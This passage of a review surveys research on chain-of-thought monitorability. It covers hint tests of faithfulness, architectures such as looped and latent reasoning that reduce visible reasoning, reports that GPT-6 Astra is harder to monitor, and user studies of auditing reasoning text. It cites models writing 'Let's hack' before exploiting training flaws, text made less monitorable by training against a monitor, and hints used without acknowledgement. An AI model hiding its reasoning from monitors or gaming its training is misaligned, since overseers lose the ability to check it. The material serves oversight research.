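Suppose a user asks a language model to name the person 100 levels above an employee in a company's hierarchy. The model has to look up the employee's manager, then that manager's manager, and so on. If each look-up takes two layers, a model with 36 layers can do 18 look-ups before it has to write a name. To do all 100, it has to write at least five names before the answer. The text could still omit the other 94 managers between the employee and the answer.

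Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that this argument does not guarantee that people can understand what a model writes. A model could in principle give words private meanings, though the researchers think this is unlikely by default because models learn to write from human text. They also note that the text may leave out some of the relevant reasoning, even on a hard problem, and that some harmful actions may not require much reasoning.

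The argument helps explain the results of the hint tests. Copying a letter from a prompt takes almost no calculation, so the model doesn't need to write about it. Anthropic acknowledged that its questions were not hard enough to require written reasoning and suggested that harder tasks might give better results.

Anthropic also tried to improve faithfulness by training Claude on difficult mathematics and programming problems, where written steps are more useful. The rate at which Claude acknowledged hints in its text at first rose by a relative 63% on one set of questions and 41% on another, then levelled off at 28% and 20%. A model can learn to depend on its text for difficult calculations and still not mention an influence on its answer that it can use without writing it down.

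Models also often write out steps that they don't need. Korbak and colleagues call this a propensity to think out loud and consider it less dependable than a need to write steps out, because a change in training could remove it. Much of a reasoning text may be there only because of this propensity.

### Models that need less text

How much a model has to write depends on how much reasoning it can do without writing. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models with lower perplexity after their initial training are better at reasoning without text. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word. A model with a perplexity of 4 is, on average, as uncertain as if choosing among four equally likely words.

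Developers try to lower perplexity because doing so generally makes models more capable, so this trend is a side effect of ordinary progress. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026), draganover describes a strong correlation between the two and asks leading developers to publish their own figures. Better prediction may not itself be the cause, because larger models usually have both lower perplexity and more layers. Either way, an auditor would have less to read. A model that could do 30 look-ups in a row instead of 18 would need to write only three names instead of five.

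OpenAI found that some changes to a model's architecture also improve its ability to reason without text. It uses this ability as a proxy for monitorability, but an imperfect one, because a model that can solve a problem without text may still write out its steps. Its other proxy is how well a model can control what it writes in its reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase this control. OpenAI concludes that reasoning text will become harder to monitor as models become more capable.

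One architectural change is the looped transformer, which runs the same layers several times for each word, a technique also called recurrent depth. Four passes through 36 layers allow as many consecutive calculations as 144 layers, without adding any learned numbers. In latent reasoning, the model feeds its final list of numbers straight back into the first layer instead of choosing a word and using that as its next input. A late result can therefore reach the first layer again without appearing in the text.

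| Design | Look-ups in a row | Names it has to write |
|---|---|---|
| 36 layers, one pass | 18 | 5 |
| 36 layers, four passes | 72 | 1 |
| Latent reasoning | no fixed limit | 0 |

These numbers are only minimums, calculated as if the model used its layers perfectly, which a real one would not. A looped model still writes text in the usual way and may write far more than it needs to. A latent model, however, may have no text to read for much of its reasoning. MAC's memory was an early example of the same problem. Korbak and colleagues suggest that hybrid designs might keep some of the reasoning visible.

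### Reports about GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, several reports connected these ideas to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) cites a report in *The Information* that Astra has a new architecture that could make its reasoning harder to monitor. It also quotes the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who said that this, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) quotes a *TechCrunch* article that attributes the term "recurrent depth" to *The Information*'s report.

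Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, describes the claims about the architecture as rumours and questions whether looping is related to hiding the reasoning text. The doubt is reasonable because looping reduces how much a model needs to write but does not remove any text it does write.

The evidence that Astra's text contains less useful information is stronger than the evidence about the cause. OpenAI reported that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) also describes safety researchers who think the model does less of its reasoning in visible text. A new architecture could have caused this, but so could lower perplexity or a change in training.

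The trend extends beyond Astra. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tested leading models for the UK's AI Security Institute before the models were released, and tracked the properties that make them monitorable. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, they report that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

### The case for reading the text anyway

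Incomplete reasoning text can still contain information that is available nowhere else. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* says that monitoring the reasoning text could be far more effective than monitoring only a model's actions and outputs. Korbak and colleagues report that such monitoring has caught models that wrote "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in their training, or that explained they were transferring money because a website had instructed them to.

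A mention in the text of something that influenced the answer is much stronger evidence than the lack of one. Suppose 10% of a model's answers depend on a planted hint, and the text mentions the hint in a quarter of those cases but never mentions one that had no effect. Whenever the text mentions a hint, the answer depended on it. If the text doesn't mention a hint, the probability that the answer depended on one falls only from 10% to 0.075/0.975, or 7.7%. Reading the text is still worthwhile because it catches a quarter of the cases.

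When a problem is hard, the absence of any sign of misconduct in the text can be more informative. If misconduct required a long calculation that the model could not do internally, some trace of the calculation would have to appear in the text. An auditor relying on this would first need to measure how much reasoning the model can do without writing it down, and repeat the measurement for every new model.

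### Rewarding informative text

Developers may also be able to train models to write more informative text. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a method, first published in October 2026 with two colleagues, that adds a stage at the end of training. It rewards reasoning text for being informative about the model's own output. The measure is mutual information, which is the average over many texts and outputs of:

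log₂ [P(output, given the question and the text) / P(output, given the question alone)]

Suppose a model answers "yes" to a question half the time, averaged over all the texts it might write. A text that raises the probability of "yes" to 0.97 provides log₂(0.97/0.5) = 0.96 bits of information about that answer. If the average probability was already 0.97, a text that leaves it there provides no information about the answer.

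The method needs neither labelled examples nor a monitor. Avoiding a monitor matters because rewarding a model for satisfying one may teach it to write text that looks acceptable. Korbak and colleagues had warned that training directly on the content of the reasoning could make it a less faithful account of how the model reaches its decisions.

Bakker and Anwar tested the method on three models whose reasoning text had become harder to monitor. One had been trained to shorten its text, one had been trained against a monitor, and one had been trained on artificial documents. The method made the text easier to monitor in all three. In models without this problem, it made unsafe responses easier for monitors to predict from the text, and made the text more relevant to the final answer and more consistent with the output.

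Greater relevance to the answer supports premise 1, since it suggests that the model makes more use of what it writes. The reward does less to ensure premise 2. A text arguing that fish causes cancer strongly predicts the answer "fish", even if the model chose that answer because of a hint. The text would earn the same reward for predicting the answer whether or not it mentioned the hint. Hint tests before and after the training would show whether the text also describes more accurately what influenced the answer.

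## User studies of written reasoning

Written reasoning that is informative about a model's answer helps a human auditor only if the auditor can use it. In the studies so far, people have been good at finding planted mistakes in short texts, but poor at telling which steps the model used and at best slightly better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

### How easy the text is to follow

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, asked 100 people to rate reasoning text on a scale from 1 to 5. The questions were about events that overlapped in time, and each came with the facts needed to answer it. Each person saw five questions, their answers and one of four kinds of text:

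- raw reasoning text from DeepSeek's R1
- summaries of that text, in under 100 words, by another language model
- explanations that the same language model wrote after seeing R1's text and answer
- verified text, which a rule-based program put together from the relevant facts

| Text | Could follow each step | Mental demand |
|---|---|---|
| Raw R1 text | 3.46 | 4.65 |
| Summary | 4.54 | 2.87 |
| Later explanation | 4.28 | 2.92 |
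| Verified text | 4.84 | 2.31 |

People found the raw text the hardest to follow by a wide margin. Its rating of 3.46 is about 62% of the way from the bottom of the scale to the top. Emmons and colleagues' automated grader gave each of the five models it assessed at least 97% of the maximum legibility score. The two studies used different models and questions, but fatigue doesn't affect an automated grader, so its scores may overstate how clear the text is to people.

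Although a rule-based program wrote the verified text, it also got the highest rating, 4.86, for helping people understand why the model reached its conclusion. Jacovi and Goldberg would predict this, since readers can judge only whether an explanation is plausible.

Bhambri and colleagues also trained four small language models on each kind of text. Three of the four were most accurate when trained on raw R1 text. The verified text, which people found clearest, and the deliberately wrong text were among the least effective. *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) reports that correct reasoning text led to a correct answer on only 28% of the test problems, and that training on incorrect text did not necessarily lower accuracy.

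They conclude that developers should design one text for a model to learn from and another for its users to read. The results don't show that clarity itself makes a model less accurate, because R1's text is also much longer than the verified text and contains different material. Using separate texts would also make the model harder to audit, because it would not have used the clearer text to reach its answer.

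### Which steps the model used

In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025), 80 people with university degrees tried to work out which earlier sentence in a reasoning text had influenced a later one. The researchers found the correct answers with a removal test:

1. Pick a target sentence, and keep the question and everything the model wrote before the target.
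2. Delete one earlier sentence.
3. Have the model write the target sentence again.
4. If the new sentence means something different, the target depends on the deleted sentence.

The model always output its most likely next word, so any change had to come from the deletion. A second language model rated the similarity of the old and new sentences from 0 to 10. Levy and colleagues counted scores of 2 or less as a change and 8 or more as no change, and left out everything in between.

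One of the problems asks how many metres James runs in a week if he runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The target sentence in the model's text is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The four options were:

| Option | Earlier sentence |
|---|---|
| A | remarks that James is doing sprints |
| B | repeats the number of sprints and their length |
| C | "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." |
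| D | proposes to understand the components first |

The correct answer is C, although B looks like the natural choice because it contains the number 60. When the researchers deleted B, the model still wrote that each sprint is 60 metres, presumably because it could read the length in the question. When they deleted C, the model began its next sentence with "So first, maybe I should find". C's announcement seems to have led the model to go through the facts one at a time. Without it, the model moved on to planning the calculation.

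Each person answered 50 such questions. As a hint, they saw the start of the sentence the model wrote after the deletion. They chose correctly 29.0% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The standard deviation across people was 8.6 points, so the margin of error on the average is 1.96 × 8.6/√80, or 1.9 points. People therefore did slightly better than chance on these questions. The best person scored 48%. People with a scientific or technical background did no better than others, and neither did people who took longer over a question.

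Agreement between participants was not a good indicator of correctness either. On 25 of the questions, at least half of the participants chose the same sentence, and that sentence was correct on 10 of them (40%). (The paper's abstract gives 42%, which is impossible with 25 questions.) Guessing would give 10 or more correct answers about 7% of the time, so it is uncertain whether even the popular choices beat chance.

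People chose correctly 37.8% of the time for texts written by DeepSeek-R1 and 20.9% for those written by Qwen3-32B. A score below 25% means something in Qwen3's text led people to choose the wrong sentences, as B probably does in the sprint example. However, each model supplied only about half of the 50 questions, so part of the difference may come from which questions the researchers happened to select.

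### How much the removal test can show

Deleting one sentence at a time misses steps that the model used if the same information is available elsewhere. B may be one of these steps, because the question also gives the length of a sprint. Some of the participants' answers that were counted as mistakes may therefore have been correct in the ordinary sense that the model used the step.

The wording of a step can also change without its logic changing. In another problem, 25% of the 16 remaining students in a dance class take jazz. The model writes that it will calculate 25% of 16, then notes that 25% is a quarter and divides 16 by 4. When Levy and colleagues deleted the statement about what it would calculate, the model multiplied 16 by 0.25 instead. Both methods give four students, but the test counts the second sentence as different.

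Always taking the most likely word can also exaggerate small effects. Suppose the model would write one sentence with a probability of 51% and another with 49%, and deleting a step reverses these figures. Each probability has changed by only two points, but the test records a complete change of sentence. Du and colleagues avoided this problem by sampling many continuations.

The problems were also easy. Both models solved all 15, and might have solved many without writing anything out. On harder problems, more sentences might contain results that the model needs later, and people might recognise these sentences more easily.

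These objections weaken the claim that people misunderstand how a model reaches its answer, because the test measured only what the model wrote next. But they don't explain why people could not predict the effect of a deletion even with a hint. Readers seem to look for the sentence that gives a logical reason for the target, but a remark with no mathematical content can determine what the model does next. This is evidence against premise 3 of the argument for auditing, that the reader's account of how the steps connect matches how the model uses them.

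### Finding a planted mistake

Lim and colleagues had better results when they asked people to find mistakes. They used GPT-5 to solve problems in arithmetic, logic and general knowledge, and presented its reasoning in six formats. They kept only problems that GPT-5 had solved correctly in every format, then inserted one mistake, either a wrong calculation or a false premise, into some of the texts.

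Fifty students each looked at one problem in all six formats, some with a mistake and some without, and picked the faulty step or said there was none. Later they chose the format they had found most helpful overall.

| Format | What it displays | Found the right step | False alarms | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | an answer without a request for reasoning | 15 of 25 | 3 of 24 | 3 |
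| Plain step-by-step | one series of steps | 21 of 22 | 2 of 26 | 11 |
| Self-consistency | several attempts and their most common answer | 30 of 41 | 13 of 104 | 0 |
| Plan-and-Solve | a plan, then its execution | 12 of 21 | 5 of 26 | 13 |
| Least-to-Most | a series of smaller questions | 19 of 21 | 5 of 24 | 11 |
| Buffer of Thoughts | a general template, then its application | 12 of 23 | 4 of 23 | 7 |

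With plain step-by-step text, people found the faulty step 95.5% of the time and raised false alarms on 7.7% of the correct texts. With Plan-and-Solve, the most popular format, the figures were 57.1% and 19.2%. Lim and colleagues conclude that people prefer more structured formats but check simpler ones better.

The difference of 38 percentage points in finding the mistake is probably real, since the margin of error is about 23 points. The percentages leave out people who noticed no mistake or couldn't say where it was, but including them changes the comparison little. Of all participants, 21 of 24 found the mistake in plain text and 12 of 24 in Plan-and-Solve. Plan-and-Solve may be harder to check because a plan and its execution often mention the same quantity, so a reader may notice that something is wrong but blame the wrong mention.

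The rest of the conclusion is less secure. The two formats differ by only three responses in false alarms and two votes in popularity. People also found the mistake in Least-to-Most, another structured format, almost as often as in plain text. The results therefore count against only some structured formats.

People often found the faulty step without understanding the fault. When they picked the right step in plain text, they chose the right type of mistake in only 10 of 21 cases, and with Plan-and-Solve they did so in none of 12.

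The task was also easier than a real audit. The texts averaged 3.8 steps, so guessing a step at random would be right about a quarter of the time, while Qwen3-8B's texts on competition problems had a median of over 300 steps. The students saw the same problem six times, so they could notice a mistake by comparing the texts. The researchers had also planted the mistakes in otherwise correct texts, and a model's own mistakes may fit in better with the surrounding steps. The 95.5% figure is good evidence that people can check a short argument on a subject they know, but not much evidence about whether they can check a long one.

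### Checking an argument and explaining a model

Levy and colleagues' results are compatible with those of Lim and colleagues because the studies tested different tasks. Finding a mistake is part of a soundness audit, and predicting the effect of a deletion is part of a process audit. If a text about James's sprints gives 3 × 3 × 60 as 450, anyone who knows arithmetic can see that the answer should be 540. Arithmetic doesn't help a reader predict what the model would write if an earlier remark were deleted, because that depends on how the model tends to behave.

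Lim and colleagues' participants showed the same contrast. They could usually find a mistake in a four-step text, but they agreed little when asked, on a separate problem, to pick the step that led most directly to the answer. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 if everyone agrees and 0 if they agree no more often than chance, was 0.30 for plain step-by-step text and between 0.11 and 0.37 across the six formats.

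So a soundness audit of a short text looks feasible, while a process audit by reading alone does not.

### Judging answers that people can't check

Auditing matters most when readers could not have solved the problem themselves. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) recruited people who had finished secondary school and gave them problems from an entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. Each person judged eight of R1's answers, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. Each of the five groups had 25 people.

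| Displayed with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% |
| Raw reasoning text | 75% | 54% |
| Summary of the text | 66% | 51% |
| Argument for the answer | 74% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning text persuades people to accept answers, right or wrong, but their figures for raw reasoning text don't quite support this. People who saw it accepted more of the right answers and no more of the wrong ones, so it seems to have helped them a little. But it did not help them catch mistakes, which is the purpose of an audit, and they still accepted more than half of the wrong answers.

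Palod and colleagues recommend giving people arguments for and against the answer, because only this display raised acceptance of right answers and noticeably lowered acceptance of wrong ones. The idea is sensible, but the study is too small to establish that it works. Each percentage comes from about 100 judgements, so the drop in acceptance of wrong answers from 54% to 47% has a margin of error of at least 14 points. Even the 15-point rise in acceptance of right answers when people saw the raw text has a margin of about 13 points.

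People's sense that a text was helpful was again a poor guide to whether they had judged the answer correctly. When they found R1's raw text helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers, and 56% of their judgements were correct. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 36%, and 67% of their judgements were correct. One explanation is that R1 writes more confusing text when it is getting a problem wrong, so readers who give up on the text and reject the answer are often right. If so, developers who tidy up the text may remove a useful sign that the answer is wrong.

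People also misjudged which displays described R1's reasoning. A different model had written the argument for the answer afterwards, yet people rated it as helpful for understanding how the AI had reached the answer in 83% of cases, compared with 57% for the raw text.

### Solving problems with a model's help

In a much larger study, *Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026), 559 people solved ten logic problems like those in the American law school admission test, with an AI assistant beside each problem. One group saw only the assistant's answers. Another saw a summary of its reasoning with each answer. A third saw the full reasoning first and had to press a button to reveal the answer. The researchers chose problems so that the assistant was right on exactly half of them, which meant that anyone who always copied it would get five of the ten right.

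| | Answer only | Summary | Full text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Own estimate of problems solved | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Trust in the assistant (1 to 5) | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |

Summaries made people trust the assistant more without making them more accurate. The comparison is clean because GPT-5 produced the answers for both groups. The margin of error on the difference in scores is about 0.3, so the summaries are unlikely to have raised the average score by more than a quarter of a problem out of ten.

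The lower score with full text is harder to interpret. GPT-5's full text is not available, so Fernandes and colleagues used a smaller open model, gpt-oss-20b, for that group. The two models were equally accurate on the ten problems, but people could also ask follow-up questions, and the smaller model may have answered those less well. Hiding the answer behind a button may also have affected the score.

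Participants' comments about their experience suggest another reason. In the full-text group, 35% described relying on the assistant as their main source of answers, compared with 28% in the summary group. One person complained that the responses were "so incredibly long", and others asked the assistant to shorten them. People who give up on a long text may accept its conclusion, which would bring their score closer to 5.

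About a fifth of the full-text group and over a quarter of the summary group worked out their own answer and then compared it with the assistant's. Fernandes and colleagues recommend designing systems to encourage this by asking for the user's reasoning before showing the model's. They had hoped the button would encourage this too, but people rarely mentioned it.

### Confidence and accuracy

People in all three groups thought they had solved about eight problems. Their confidence in individual answers averaged 81% to 83%, whichever display they used. Those who saw the full text solved fewer problems than the others, so they overestimated their scores the most.

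Fernandes and colleagues paired one right and one wrong answer from the same person and calculated how often the person was more confident in the right one. Chance would give 50%. The result was 59% for people who saw only the model's answers, 59% for those who saw summaries of its reasoning and 56% for those who saw the full text. Reading the model's reasoning therefore did not measurably help people tell their right answers from their wrong ones.

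They also calculated a Brier score, which combines both aspects of confidence:

Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)²

The score is the average squared difference between a person's confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. If someone is 80% confident in every answer and gets six out of ten right, the score is 0.6 × 0.2² + 0.4 × 0.8² = 0.28. Someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. The three groups averaged 0.289, 0.296 and 0.342, so each group would have scored better by reporting 50% every time.

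People who said they carefully planned, monitored and evaluated their work with the assistant were slightly more overconfident than others. Asking users whether they check a model's reasoning therefore cannot replace testing whether they do.

The study probably overstates the harm misplaced trust does in everyday use, since leading models are right far more than half the time on most questions people ask them.

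Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the reasoning*, found a more encouraging result with 68 people checking factual claims. Correct reasoning increased their trust, confidence and willingness to take the model's advice, compared with incorrect reasoning. So people were responding to the content to some extent, as premise 5 requires. But they trusted the model more when its reasoning sounded certain and less when it sounded unsure, which helps only if the model's wording matches how likely it is to be right. It made no significant difference whether the reasoning appeared at once, after a delay or only on request.

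Showing reasoning may also make people less inclined to check an answer elsewhere. Lim and colleagues asked their participants whether they would verify the reasoning before making a real decision, on a scale from 1 (definitely) to 5 (no). The direct answer scored 1.84, and the five formats with more reasoning scored between 2.30 and 2.64. Being less inclined to verify is reasonable only if people have already checked the steps rather than just seen them.

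### Displays that make long texts easier to read

In a survey for *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), which presents an interactive tool for diagnosing errors in reasoning text, eight of nine experienced users said they reviewed such text sometimes or often. The researchers had sought people who knew reasoning models well, so most users probably review it less often.

*ReTrace* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) tries to make long texts manageable by organising them. The system gives R1's text to another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which divides it into up to four phases: defining the problem, finding a first solution, checking it and giving the final answer. Gemini also briefly summarises each phase and the smaller parts within it. Readers start with the summaries and click through to R1's own words.

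ReTrace displays the phases in two ways. One fills the screen with a coloured block for each phase, which makes the overall structure clear but gives a short phase as much space as a long one. The other is a timeline in which the length of each phase matches its number of steps. This keeps the order clear, but a short and important phase is easy to miss.

Felder and colleagues compared both displays with plain text in a study of 18 people, who each used all three. The problems were a reading question, an arithmetic question and a logic puzzle. People understood the model's reasoning more accurately with either display than with plain text, and felt that it took less effort.

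Part of this improvement may come from Gemini's summaries. The comprehension test included summarising the model's strategy, and the displays already summarised every phase. Someone could do well by reading only those summaries and none of R1's own text. That would save effort for a user who wants the gist, but an auditor would be relying on Gemini to summarise R1's reasoning correctly.

In one example from the paper, R1 works out that Betty needs $5 more to buy a wallet, then repeats the calculation several times and gets the same result. ReTrace labels two of these passages "Correction", although there was nothing to correct. A reader who saw only the label might think that R1 had made a mistake and fixed it. So premise 2, that each step does what its label says, depends on Gemini as well as R1.

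Felder and colleagues' display can make it easier to find and check a passage in R1's text, which helps with auditing whether the reasoning is sound. A clearer layout cannot show whether the model used the passage, and Felder and colleagues do not claim that the text matches R1's internal computation.

Other displays have had mixed effects on judgement. *Human-AI Chain-of-Thought, a collaborative workspace for sensemaking, visualization, steering, validation, and trust* (2026) reviews several of them. In one study, highlighting in the reasoning text helped people recognise right answers but also made wrong answers more persuasive. In another, the effect of diagrams on people's calibration depended on the type of task. The review recommends evaluating readability, preference, correctness and calibrated trust separately. There is good evidence for ReTrace's readability, but the study by Lim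 and colleagues gives a reason not to infer preference, correctness or calibrated trust from it.

### Weaker models as test readers

Studies with people are slow and expensive, so they rarely cover more than a few texts or models. Roytburg and colleagues used weaker language models as readers, which let them test more than 84,000 texts on problems in mathematics, science and law school admission logic. For their main score, they give a small model longer and longer beginnings of a text and average its accuracy at finishing the problem.

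The following invented example has only four lengths. Both texts end with the small model answering 90% of the problems correctly.

| Share of the text provided | Text that explains as it goes | Text that skips steps |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 30% | 20% |
| 50% | 50% | 20% |
| 75% | 70% | 30% |
| 100% | 90% | 90% |
| Average | 60% | 40% |

The first text scores higher because a weaker reader can use it before the end. A text that gave away the answer in its first line would also score well, so Roytburg and colleagues repeated the analysis using only the part of each text before the correct answer appeared. The ranking of the models stayed similar, with an average correlation of 0.84, and adjusting for text length also left it broadly the same.

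Among the models tested, more accurate ones tended to write text that was less useful to weaker models, with a correlation of −0.39. The exceptions included Kimi-K2-Thinking, which was among the most accurate models and wrote the most useful text, and R1, which came third. Better reasoning therefore does not necessarily make a model's text less useful.

Oversight depends more on whether a weak reader can check a text than on whether it can finish one. Roytburg and colleagues found some evidence that the two abilities are related. Their score helped predict how well weak models could verify a text in mathematics and logic, but less so for questions that depended on facts. This makes sense because a reader can check a calculation from the text itself, whereas a false claim about chemistry may look as clear as a true one.

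A weak model is a better stand-in for an automated monitor than for a person. R1 ranked near the top in this test, but people in Bhambri and colleagues' study found its kind of raw text the hardest to follow. Its texts are long and often repetitive, which gives a small model more chances to pick up the information it needs but means more reading for a person. Developers who chose a model by this score alone might end up with reasoning text that people would skip, even if a monitor could use it.
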